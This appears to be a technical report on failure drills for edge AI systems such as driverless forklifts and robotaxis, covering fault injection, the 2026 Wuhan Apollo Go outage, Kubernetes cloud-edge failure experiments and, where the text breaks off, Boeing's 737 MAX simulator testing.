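# Failure drills for edge AI systems: testing what happens when the cloud link fails, sensors conflict and no operator answers

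## What a failure drill tests, and the terms it uses

A failure drill is a planned test in which engineers make part of a system fail, or remove a person it relies on, and compare the system's response with one they wrote down beforehand. This report covers drills for edge AI systems, which are vehicles, robots, pumps and other machines whose AI model runs on board or nearby, usually with a cloud service and human operators behind it. In *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI*, Pittorino and Roveri (2026) characterise edge AI by its working conditions, in which small computers have to stay useful for long periods in the physical world while their power, computing time and network connection fluctuate. These machines pass problems they cannot resolve alone to the cloud service or an operator, and a drill tests what happens when the one they need is unavailable.

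### One decision, from sensor to log

An imaginary driverless forklift is working in a warehouse when its camera and laser scanner detect something in the aisle. A model on the forklift's own computer classifies the object as a person, pallet, vehicle or unknown, and gives the result a confidence score. If the score is high, the forklift acts at once. If it is low, the forklift sends the images to a cloud service, which may be able to resolve the uncertainty using a larger model and a map of the day's traffic. If it can't, the cloud service refers the case to an operator in a control room, who chooses whether the forklift should wait, reverse or go round. The forklift carries out the choice, and a log stores the images, the choice and the result.

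Each step can fail in its own way. Dust on the lens produces an image that looks plausible but is wrong. The local model labels a crouching person "pallet" with high confidence, so nobody further along sees the case. The cloud service may be down, or so slow that its answer fits a scene that has since changed. The operator may be busy with another machine or have no authority over that hall. An instruction to reverse may arrive after somebody has walked up behind the forklift. If the log is stored in the cloud, it will have a gap for the minutes when the connection was down.

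Escalation means passing a decision from the system to a person, or from one person to the next. A silent failure is a wrong result that comes with no error or warning, as with the crouching person above. Silent failures are hard to escalate because escalation usually depends on some sign of trouble.

### Fault, error and failure

The basic terms come from dependability research, the branch of computing that studies when people can justifiably trust a system's service. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. On the forklift, a broken antenna cable is a fault.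 The error is the ten-minute-old traffic map that the software keeps using. The failure occurs when the forklift drives into an aisle that another vehicle has since entered.

The chain from fault to error to failure often stops early. A fault can lie dormant, as a break in a spare cable does until somebody needs the spare. Many errors never have an effect outside the system, such as a stale map in a forklift that stays parked. Avižienis and colleagues add that a fault from outside does damage only where it meets a weakness inside. A lost connection is dangerous to the forklift because its software does not check the age of the map. Engineers cut the connection in a drill to find weaknesses like this missing check.

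What counts as a fault also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. When a cloud provider's service fails, that failure is a fault for the forklift that relies on it. The taxonomy places administrators, communication links and power supplies in a computer system's environment, but it also allows for a larger system that includes the people who repair the machine. A failure drill needs that larger boundary. If the system includes its operators, an operator who does not answer is a fault that engineers can inject like any other.

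A system in a degraded mode has lost something it needs but still provides part of its service. For example, the forklift might continue at walking pace and stay out of crossings, provided someone has specified that mode in advance and the forklift actually enters it.

A network partition, a common fault in systems of this kind, is a break in communication that leaves the parts running but unable to reach each other. The forklift and the cloud both keep working, but their records of where everything is increasingly differ. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 failures that followed from partitions in 25 widely used distributed systems. Most had catastrophic effects, such as lost data or crashes, and most were easy to provoke, since cutting off a single computer could be enough. In slides on the same study, Alquraan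 and colleagues remark that administrators tend to believe their systems tolerate partitions. The study started from failures that had already happened, so it doesn't show how often partitions lead to failures, and its cases come from data systems rather than heavy machinery. But it gives good reason to test whether software can handle a lost connection.

A partition can also be partial, meaning that it disrupts communication between some machines in a cluster but not all (Alkhatib, 2022). In the warehouse, the forklift might still reach the cloud while the operator's screen cannot. The cloud service would then record that the forklift is healthy and that its request for help was delivered, even though no one has seen the request.

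### Fault injection and chaos engineering

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault to observe its effects. The technique goes back to the 1970s, and much of its method comes from research on computers that had to keep running when components broke. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, injected physical faults into prototypes to check whether the protective mechanisms worked. Messaline, a tool from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, forced false signals onto the pins of chips. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, mention its use on a railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes for trains. Netflix developed a similar practice after moving its video service to rented cloud servers. Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off the company's working servers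 at random, and compared this to puncturing a tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon to make sure one can still change it. The program ran in the middle of the business day, with engineers standing by.

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned the practice into a method. Chaos engineering is fault injection run as an experiment on a distributed system, often while real users depend on it. Engineers first choose a measure of normal behaviour, which at Netflix was the number of videos users start each second. They then state a hypothesis and try to disprove it by introducing a fault. One example in the paper is the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers would make it fail for a small group of users, leave a control group alone, and expect both groups to start videos at about the same rate, since the player can start a video from the beginning.

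To use this method on forklifts, engineers have to state in the hypothesis what should change during the failure as well as what should stay the same. At Netflix, a good result is that viewers hardly notice the failure, but a forklift that loses its connection near people may have to stop. The hypothesis could be, for example, that the disconnected forklift stops within three seconds while the others move as many pallets an hour as usual.

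It also needs a stricter limit on harm. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an online statement of the method, requires engineers to limit the damage an experiment can do, its "blast radius", but strongly recommends experimenting on live traffic. These two principles conflict when a machine can injure someone. Practice may be more cautious than the principles. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the subject, found that normal behaviour and hypotheses were among the most frequent topics and experiments in production among the less frequent ones. Chris Ashton of Microsoft advises teams to begin in a test environment, restrict who can inject faults, and keep a way to end the experiment abruptly. He cites the 1986 Chernobyl accident as a warning. According to O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, the accident began with an attempt to verify a backup power source for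 the coolant pumps. For the forklift, a sensible limit would be one vehicle in a closed aisle, with dummies in place of people and someone's hand on the emergency stop.

A failure drill borrows from both fault injection and chaos engineering. Microsoft's *Fault Injection Testing* describes fault injection as a test of one condition and chaos engineering as a way of generating new information. A drill has a written expected response, like a test. But it also includes people, so it resembles what Ashton calls a game day, a coordinated simulation of an outage that also tests the human procedures.

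### Four questions and their pass conditions

A failure drill tests whether the system stops where it should, whether it reaches a person with the authority to act, whether that person gets enough information to decide, and whether someone or something records the correction. Each test needs a pass condition that an observer can check. "The operator was informed", for example, means little unless the drill defines what would count as not being informed.

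Suppose the drill cuts the forklift's connection as it approaches a crossing with an unidentified object ahead. The forklift normally sends the cloud service a short signal every second. When the signals stop, the service alerts the shift supervisor over a separate phone network. The figures below are illustrative.

| Question | Pass condition | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The forklift stands still before the marked line within 3 seconds of the cut, and stays there until a person releases it | A "stopped" message without a measurement at the wheels |
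| Person | A supervisor who may release the forklift acknowledges the alert within 2 minutes; otherwise the alert goes to a named deputy | A delivered message that nobody has acknowledged |
| Information | From the screen alone, the supervisor correctly states the forklift's last known position, the age of the last image and the available options, then picks an option that the written response allows | A right choice made by guesswork, or after a walk to the aisle |
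| Record | A colleague who was absent can reconstruct from the log who changed what, when, on what information and with what effect | An entry that somebody wrote from memory the next day |

The decision context is the information that arrives with an escalated decision, and the correction log is the record of what the person changed. In this scenario the context will be incomplete because the last image was taken before the cut. If the screen shows the image without its age, the supervisor could release the forklift into an aisle where someone is now standing.

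Conditions of this kind have a forerunner in Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, who reduced the behaviour of a system under test to statements that are either true or false, such as "error signalled" or "proper service delivered". For each statement they measured the share of runs in which it had become true by a given time:

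C(t) = N(t) / n

Here n is the number of runs and N(t) the number in which the statement was true by time t. If the forklift stops within three seconds in 17 of 20 runs, C(3) is 0.85. A deadline matters for another reason too. When observation ends after ten minutes and the supervisor has not answered, nobody can tell a late answer from one that would never have come. (How many runs are enough depends on the failure rate that the engineers want to rule out.)

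Arlat and colleagues make two more distinctions that apply to drills. First, a run in which the injected fault never produces an error doesn't test the protective mechanisms, so cutting a parked forklift's connection should be recorded as "no result" rather than a pass. Second, they separate detection from tolerance, having seen errors that a system apparently tolerated without ever detecting them. From across the hall, a forklift that stops because a pallet blocks it looks the same as one that stops because it detected the lost connection, so the log has to show why it stopped.

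### Why model accuracy does not answer them

An accuracy benchmark measures how often a model gives the right answer on a fixed set of labelled examples. Suppose the forklift's model labels 99% of 10,000 images correctly, and the connection is down for 0.1% of working time. If the images are a fair sample of that time, about ten were taken during an outage. Getting all ten wrong would lower the model's score by only a tenth of a percentage point. Even if the model got them all right, the forklift could still fail to stop, because the benchmark doesn't test brakes, phones or supervisors.

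Pittorino and Roveri argue that risk in long operation is concentrated in brief, rare intervals, such as loss of connection, which averages hide. The failures they list include missed escalations and brittle behaviour offline, and they call for evaluation with controlled faults such as sensor dropout and lost data packets. Their position paper includes no measurements of how large the effect is. The arithmetic above holds without them, because a condition that makes up a thousandth of the sample can move the average by at most a thousandth.

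Testing the four steps separately can hide how often the whole sequence fails. Suppose each step works in 95% of cases and the steps fail independently of one another. All four then work in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.8145 of cases, or about 81%. At least one step fails in nearly one case in five, although each of the four teams can truthfully report 95%.

It is doubtful that the four steps are independent, because the stop command, the alert, the images and the log entry may all travel over one network. In the extreme case, where a dead network causes every failure, all four steps work in 95% of cases, compared with 81% if they were independent. In the other 5%, however, the forklift keeps moving, nobody is alerted, no images are available and no record survives. If the steps were independent, the probability of all four failing at once would be 0.05 to the fourth power, or about six in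 a million. With the shared network it is one in twenty, about eight thousand times as high.

Separate tests cannot reveal this, because each team runs its test with the network up or simulates an outage for its own part only. Ashton warns against inferring a whole system's resilience from that of its components, and notes that investigations of past incidents have found local power outages and equipment failures to be single points of failure. Shared causes also affect which fault a drill should simulate. Netflix's engineers, writing in ACM Queue, observed that a power cut, a broken disk and a network partition all make a server unavailable. Switching off a single server is therefore a fair way to simulate all three, but the same method doesn't work for a chain of four steps. A power cut in the warehouse may take down the supervisor's phone system along with the forklift's connection, whereas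 a drill that only switches off the forklift's radio leaves the phones working.

### Robustness tests and incidents

People sometimes use "fault injection" to mean a robustness test, in which they blur, darken or otherwise corrupt a model's inputs and measure how far accuracy falls. Corrupted data is only one kind of injected fault. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 160 papers and code repositories, also lists faults in service interfaces, faults in network transmission and attacks from outside. A robustness test normally ends at the model's output. A drill can begin with the same blurred image, but it also tests the stop, the supervisor and the log. Both cover only the faults that engineers emulate, and neither measures how often failures will occur in service, which are limits that Hsueh and colleagues describe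 for fault injection generally. For example, a forklift that passes every run with a severed connection may still do badly when the connection drops and returns every few seconds.

An incident is a failure that nobody planned, such as the robotaxi stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco. It is more realistic than any drill because the traffic is real and the operators had no warning. But it has no hypothesis, no control group and often no complete record. Basiri and colleagues recommend past outages as a source of faults to inject. The safest use of an incident is to identify something that a drill should have tested. To claim that an earlier drill would have caught the problem, one would also have to show that the engineers would have thought of that fault, injected it on a large enough scale and acted on what they saw.

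## When the cloud service fails: the Wuhan robotaxi outage and a cloud-edge experiment

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Many reports blame a lost connection to Baidu's cloud service, but neither the company nor the authorities have confirmed this. Whatever the cause, the outage is a good guide to what a disconnection drill should test, because most of the problems came after the cars had stopped.

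### The evening of 31 March

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving calls about stationary Apollo Go cars at around 8:57 pm, as Zhang reported in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026). Videos showed cars on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered round them. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stalled, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Other estimates range from about 80 to 200. Baidu operates hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so the outage may not have affected the whole fleet.

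One passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen showed the message "Driving system malfunction. Staff are expected to arrive in 5 minutes," as translated in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. A customer service agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The door opened normally and the passenger walked away.

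Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He called customer service repeatedly but got no answer, and the app still showed his trip as active. About half an hour later, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". Wang, who reported Lu's account in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026), writes that the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. The doors worked, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic.

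HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* quotes a passenger named Lu, apparently the same man, who said the car moved to the shoulder at about 10 pm and that police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11 pm. In that version he had already waited nearly two hours by 10 pm, so his car would have stopped almost an hour before the first call to the police. Wang's version, in which the whole journey took nearly two hours, fits the police timeline better. HK01 also describes a passenger named Zhou, whose car repeatedly warned her of a problem and drove for more than ten minutes before stopping on an elevated road, where a passing traffic officer helped her leave.

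The police reported no injuries, although some of the videos that Wang describes showed other vehicles running into the backs of stopped robotaxis.

Every one of these cars would have passed a drill that checked only whether it stopped. After the cars stopped, the SOS line worked for one passenger but not for another, an arrival estimate was wrong, and an app showed a stationary car as a trip in progress. To find such problems, a drill has to put someone in the passenger seat and measure the time until help reaches the car. It also has to stop many cars at once, since a support line that can handle one call may not be able to handle a hundred.

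### What caused the stop

Police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding and said the investigation was continuing. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet, Jiemian News, that a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's backend was more likely than a driving software failure, because so many cars had stopped at once. What passengers heard about the network fits his view. But a faulty command or a bad software update could also stop many cars together, and customer service agents may well say "network" before anyone knows what has happened. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published in July, states as fact that the cars lost their cloud link but gives no source.

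Carscoops (2026) gives another account, which involves no connection fault. It cites an unnamed source who said that Baidu engineers had commanded the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* attributes the same claim to preliminary findings of the investigation, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, and says that the final report was due by the end of May. An official of Wuhan's transport bureau had promised on 2 April that the findings would be public. FintecDaily wrote on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, so both accounts remain unconfirmed.

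The two possible causes, a failed link and a command sent to the cars, call for different drills. If the link failed, engineers should cut the link and see what the cars do on their own. If somebody sent a command, even a car that handles a lost link well would have stopped, because it received a valid order over a working connection. To test for that, engineers can send a harmless command to a fleet and check what prevents a mistake from reaching every car. For example, the software might require a second person's approval, or send the command to one parked car first and wait for the result.

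### What regulators did

On 14 April, the industry ministry said that it and two other ministries had told local governments to inspect their own oversight of road tests and correct any problems, Wang and Woo reported for Reuters. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that China had stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan was also suspended, while rivals continued to run existing services. Reuters could not immediately verify the permit freeze, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

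China gradually resumed issuing robotaxi permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), again citing unnamed people. By 3 August, passengers could hail Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Bamboo Works' *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis* mentions in passing that Apollo Go was reportedly conducting safety drills and vehicle inspections in Dongguan, another Chinese city, before resuming service there.

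A draft mandatory national standard may matter more for future drills. According to the July column, the version completed on 16 June requires an automated driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy using its on-board system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Engineers can test this by cutting the link, but they would still have to decide whether stopping in the middle lane of a ring road counts as reasonable.

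### Stopping in a live lane

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle brings itself to when it cannot or should not continue. An industry insider quoted by HK01 defended the Wuhan stops in these terms, calling them an active safety strategy that a self-check had probably triggered. The insider compared them with the stoppages of Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025.

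There is a good case for stopping immediately. A car may detect a fault without detecting its full extent, and driving any further relies on parts that may no longer work. Stopping in lane needs little more than brakes, whereas pulling over requires the car to detect what is behind and beside it, predict what other drivers will do and find a gap, and any of these steps can fail. Some elevated roads may have no shoulder to pull onto. A stationary car also can't run anybody over.

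Zhu argues that the cars should ideally have continued to the roadside and pulled over. Stopping in a live lane shifts the risk to the passengers and the drivers behind. A driver approaching at 80 km/h, or 22 metres per second, who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 33 metres before braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 41 metres, so the driver must see the stopped car from about 75 metres away or swerve. That may be impossible at night if the car is just beyond a bend.

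The stop also becomes more dangerous the longer the car stays there. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and that one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid a stationary car. (Both numbers are invented, and real traffic would slow down as a queue formed.) If staff clear the car in five minutes, about 83 vehicles pass it and the expected number of collisions is 0.008, or about one for every 120 stops. If they take an hour, it is 0.1, or one for every ten stops. On these numbers, if the wait is likely to be an hour, the car should drive to the shoulder unless the chance of a crash on the way is greater than about 10%. With a five-minute wait, the threshold falls below 1%. A company that assumes its staff will arrive in five minutes could reasonably choose an immediate stop, but that choice could be badly wrong if they take an hour.

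The disagreement is mostly about what the car has lost. If it has lost only its connection to the cloud, its cameras, steering and brakes still work, and driving slowly to the next safe place is usually the better choice. If it can no longer trust its own sensors, stopping at once may be the least bad option. Lu's car later reached the shoulder, so it could drive by then, though something may have been repaired in the meantime. If Zhou's account is accurate, her car kept driving for more than ten minutes after the first warning, which might have been enough time to leave the elevated road.

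A drill should therefore specify where the car should stop as well as when. On a closed track, engineers can cut the link beside a shoulder, on a stretch without one and just after a bend, and write down beforehand where the car should stop each time. They should repeat the runs with a blocked sensor instead of a lost link, because using the same response for both faults would be too cautious for one or not cautious enough for the other.

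### The same faults in cloud-only and cloud-edge clusters

Researchers at Monash University and the University of Melbourne studied bad connections in controlled experiments by injecting network faults into small clusters of computers running Kubernetes. Kubernetes is software that distributes programs across many machines and restarts them when they fail. Each machine in a cluster is called a node, and a central controller decides which programs run on which node. The programs run in small bundles called pods.

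Chen, Goudarzi and Toosi (2025), in *Resilience Evaluation of Kubernetes in Cloud-Edge Environments via Failure Injection*, tested one cluster with four worker nodes and another with eight. They ran each cluster first as an ordinary cloud service and then as a mixture of cloud and edge. All the nodes were identical virtual machines in a research cloud. The team turned one of the four nodes, and three of the eight, into "edge" nodes by delaying their network traffic by about 200 milliseconds and dropping 10% of the packets. This reproduced a remote machine's poor connection, but not its heat, dust or small processor.

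The clusters ran an image classifier in a single pod and Sock Shop, a demonstration online shop made of 13 interdependent services. A load generator sent requests at a steady rate, in sudden bursts or in a mixture of the two, and gave up on unanswered requests after one to ten seconds. Meanwhile, the team killed programs and nodes, overloaded processors, slowed or dropped network traffic, restricted bandwidth and partitioned the network. Most faults came in four strengths. Added delay, for instance, ranged from 100 milliseconds at 25% strength to 1,000 at 100%. The team recorded response times, failures and types of error for about 57 million requests over 11,965 runs.

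To compare clusters that differ in speed to begin with, Chen and colleagues converted each response time into a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the response time under a fault, μ is the average baseline response time and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the baseline times vary. A z-score of 2 means the response was two standard deviations slower than the baseline average. The baseline was the mildest fault level, 25%, not a cluster running without faults.

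| Fault | Cloud-only z-scores | Cloud-edge z-scores |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay | Median up to 3.0, extremes to 6 at 75–100% strength | Within about 1 of the baseline at every strength |
| Network partition | Median 1.1 at 75% strength | Below 0.5 at every strength |
| Lost packets, 50–75% strength | Between 0 and 0.6 | Median above 1, extremes to 3 |
| Restricted bandwidth | Peaks at about 0.5 | Peaks at about 1.5 |

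The paper reports that cloud-edge clusters were 80% more stable under delay and partition, while cloud-only clusters were 47% more resilient under restricted bandwidth. The cloud-edge clusters were still slower under every network fault. With 16 simultaneous users, as bandwidth restrictions rose from 25% to 75% strength, the average response time rose from about 1.7 to 2.5 seconds in the cloud-only cluster and from 2.3 to 2.6 seconds in the cloud-edge cluster. The cloud-only average rose more, so the finding that cloud-only clusters were more resilient depends on how widely the individual z-scores spread.

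Chen and colleagues attribute the good edge results under delay and partition to shorter local paths and locally stored data, whereas a cloud request may pass through a chain of services and be delayed at each one. That is plausible, but part of the effect could come from the z-score formula. Suppose the cloud's baseline is 500 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100, and the edge's is 900 with a standard deviation of 400. A fault that adds 300 milliseconds to both gives the cloud a z-score of 3 and the edge one of 0.75, although users of both wait 300 milliseconds longer. An edge node with an erratic connection can therefore look stable because its normal performance varies so much. Whether a forklift meets a three-second deadline depends on the absolute response time, which a z-score doesn't show.

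In the packet-loss runs, average response time rose until the fault reached 75% strength, then fell at 100%. The team attributes the drop to survivorship bias: at full strength most requests failed or timed out, so the few that succeeded dominated the average. An engineer watching only that graph would conclude that the service had recovered when it had almost stopped working. A drill therefore has to count unanswered requests separately and treat each one as a missed deadline.

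The number of dependencies also mattered. On the smaller cluster, 43.4% of the Sock Shop runs failed, compared with 18.8% for the image classifier. On the larger one, the figures were 23.1% and 13.1%. These averages cover every kind of fault, and the two applications do very different work, so the 13 services alone can't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues list the virtual machines and simulated edge as limits of the study. The experiment provides some evidence of how service degrades when a network does, but neither application moved anything in the physical world, so it didn't test whether a machine stops in the right place.

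### When a node loses its controller

A Kubernetes node sends regular signals, called heartbeats, to show its controller that it is still working. If the connection breaks, the following happens under the usual default settings:

1. The node's own agent tries to send a heartbeat every 10 seconds, but none reaches the controller. The programs on the node keep running, because the agent doesn't need the controller to keep existing programs alive.
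2. After a grace period the controller changes the node's status to "unknown" and marks it unreachable. The grace period is 40 seconds in older releases, including the one that Chen and colleagues used, and 50 seconds in newer ones.
3. Ordinary pods may stay on an unreachable node for another 300 seconds. The controller then marks them for deletion and starts replacements on other nodes, if any of those nodes can run them.
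4. The order to delete the old pods cannot reach the disconnected node. The old copy and its replacement now run at the same time.
5. When the connection returns, the node's agent receives the order and shuts the old copy down.

With the newer settings, a replacement starts about 350 seconds after the last heartbeat. A forklift moving at 1.5 metres per second would cover 525 metres in that time. Kubernetes uses these delays to avoid moving programs after every brief interruption, but they are far too long to protect anybody in an aisle, so the forklift's own computer has to detect the lost connection and apply the brakes. Administrators can change all these values, so a team should check them in its own cluster before planning a drill.

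Running two copies of a program is more dangerous when it directs forklifts than when it displays a web page. If the program on the disconnected node gives forklifts permission to enter a crossing, the old copy still serves those on its side of the break, while the replacement serves those that can reach the cloud. Each copy may let a different forklift into the same crossing. One remedy is for the program to stop granting permission after 30 seconds without contact with the controller. The old copy would then stop more than five minutes before its replacement starts. Engineers can test this only with a cut that lasts longer than six minutes. A two-minute cut would end before the replacement started, so the drill would pass whether or not the remedy worked.

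Kubernetes has a more cautious mode, called a StatefulSet, for programs that must not run twice. It normally doesn't replace a pod in a StatefulSet until the old copy is confirmed gone or an administrator forces its deletion. This avoids duplicates but leaves the crossing without traffic control in the meantime. Moving the program to another node may be useless anyway if it depends on a camera wired to the lost one.

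To the controller, a node without power looks the same as one without a connection, but the disconnected node can still move a forklift. Switching a machine off may fairly simulate a network partition at Netflix, but at the edge it is a poor substitute for cutting the link. Heartbeats also show little about how well a node is working. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which Kubernetes' health checks often missed slow memory leaks and gradual performance loss.

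### Six ways to disconnect a machine

The simplest disconnection drill is to pull out a cable, but this doesn't test most of the interesting failures. The table lists six variants for the warehouse forklift.

| Variant | How to inject it | What it reveals that the others miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full cut | Block all traffic in both directions for longer than the longest timeout | Whether the forklift can stop or enter a degraded mode entirely on its own, and whether a second copy of a program appears |
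| Delay | Hold every message for 0.5, 2 and then 10 seconds | Decisions that are correct for a scene that has since changed, although every message arrives |
| One-way loss | Drop only messages to the forklift, then only messages from it | A forklift that appears healthy in the control room but cannot receive a stop command |
| Repeated short cuts | Break the link for 2 seconds in every 5 | Alarms and timers that reset after each brief recovery |
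| Stale replies | Answer promptly over a working link, but with old data | A missing check on the age of the data |
| Reconnection | Restore the link while commands and log entries are waiting | Old commands carried out late, expired logins and an overloaded network |

One-way loss is easy to overlook because many programs use connections in which each side confirms what it receives, and these tend to fail in both directions together. Systems that send status reports and commands over separate channels can lose just one of them. If the command channel fails, control room staff still see the forklift's position update every second and have no reason to suspect that their commands aren't arriving. To pass the test, the forklift should stop after three seconds without receiving anything from the cloud, even if its own messages are still getting through.

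An alarm can miss repeated short outages. Suppose the cloud service expects one signal per second and raises an alert after three missed signals in a row. If the link repeatedly drops for two seconds and then works for three, it is down 40% of the time, but the alarm never sounds because at most two signals are missed before one arrives and resets the count. An image that takes four uninterrupted seconds to send would never arrive. Counting missed signals over a whole minute would catch the problem, since about 24 of 60 would be missing.

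Delay and stale replies both lead to decisions based on old information, but different checks catch them. The forklift can detect a late reply with a timer that starts when it sends the question. A stale reply arrives on time. For example, the program that updates a traffic map might crash, leaving the cloud service to return a twenty-minute-old map within 50 milliseconds. The forklift can reject that map only if the map includes the time of the observations and the forklift checks that time. Engineers can test this by recording a genuine reply, moving a dummy into the aisle and playing the recording back. If the forklift drives on without a warning, they have found a silent failure.

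Reconnection needs its own test. An operator may have pressed "reverse" several times while the forklift was offline, and a system that stores undelivered commands could carry out all of them when the link returns. Each command therefore needs an expiry time, and the drill should include at least one command that expires before the link returns. The forklift's security credentials can also expire during a long outage. If they are valid for an hour, a ten-minute drill won't reveal that the forklift cannot sign in again after a ninety-minute outage.

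### How long the log lasts offline

During a cut, the forklift has to keep its log on board. How long it can do so is a matter of arithmetic:

T = (B − U) / r

B is the size of the local store, U is the part already in use and r is the rate at which new data arrives. Suppose the forklift has 8 gigabytes of free space. In normal operation, it writes 20 kilobytes of sensor readings and status messages a second, plus two images of 100 kilobytes each. At that rate of 220 kilobytes a second, the free space fills up in about ten hours, which is long enough for a night shift.

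An outage may change the rate, however. If the forklift saves ten images a second while offline to help someone reconstruct its actions later, it writes 1.02 megabytes a second and fills the store in about 2 hours and 11 minutes. An estimate based on normal operation would be more than four times as long.

Engineers also have to decide what happens when the storage is full. If new data overwrites the oldest, the images from the moment of the cut disappear first, and an investigator will probably want those most. If the forklift stops recording instead, the log will lack the correction that ended the incident. It would be better to reserve a separate area for decisions and corrections, which take up little room. At 2 kilobytes each, 50,000 entries fit in 100 megabytes.

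Suppose ten such forklifts, all with empty stores, are offline for two hours. Each accumulates about 7.3 gigabytes. When the connection returns, they go back to their normal rate and share an upload link that carries 5 megabytes a second. New data uses 2.2 megabytes a second, leaving 2.8 for the 73-gigabyte backlog, which takes more than seven hours to clear. If the link fails again after one hour, each forklift has freed only about 1 gigabyte and has roughly 1.7 gigabytes of space, enough for 27 minutes at the offline rate. A single cut, however long, would not expose this shortage of space, so the drill should include a second cut before the backlog from the first has cleared.

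## Conflicting sensors: what the Boeing 737 MAX simulator tests left out

MCAS, the flight-control function involved in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, and the people who had to correct it were in the cockpit rather than a control room. The case is still relevant because investigators documented how Boeing had tested a failure of MCAS and what the tests left out. In a simulator, Boeing's engineers moved the aircraft's tail surface as MCAS would, but they didn't reproduce the false sensor reading that could trigger this movement. That reading also causes several alarms, so the pilots in the simulator had an easier problem than the crews in the air.

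Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, described Boeing's simulator tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

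### From one false reading to several alarms

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to push the nose back down. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, also gives a commercial reason in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), which is that the MAX had to handle enough like its predecessor for pilots to switch without simulator training.

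The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side. On the Lion Air flight MCAS relied on only one of them, as PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* recounts. The failure then developed as follows:

1. The left sensor reported an angle that was far too high, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one.
2. Once the crew had retracted the flaps and was flying without the autopilot, MCAS treated the reading as real. It turned the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.
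3. The pilots pulled back on the control column and pressed the trim switches, which turn the stabilizer the other way and relieve the force on the column.
4. About five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again, because the false reading was still there.

Step 1 also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of an approaching stall. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, so the captain's readings for both differed from the first officer's, which triggered two more alerts. The Ethiopian crew received a general caution signal too.

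On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly reversed. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the switches that disconnect the stabilizer motor, but by then the stabilizer was out of position and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The flight recorder shows two brief trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that somebody had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the aircraft dived.

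### What Boeing injected

Boeing first assessed the hazard in late 2012, in a full-motion simulator. According to KNKT, Boeing's engineers commanded the stabilizer to move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it, both in level flight and in a tightening turn. The pilots saw the trim wheel spin, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading because, it told the NTSB, it wanted to evaluate the response to the stabilizer's movement, whatever the cause.

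| | Simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
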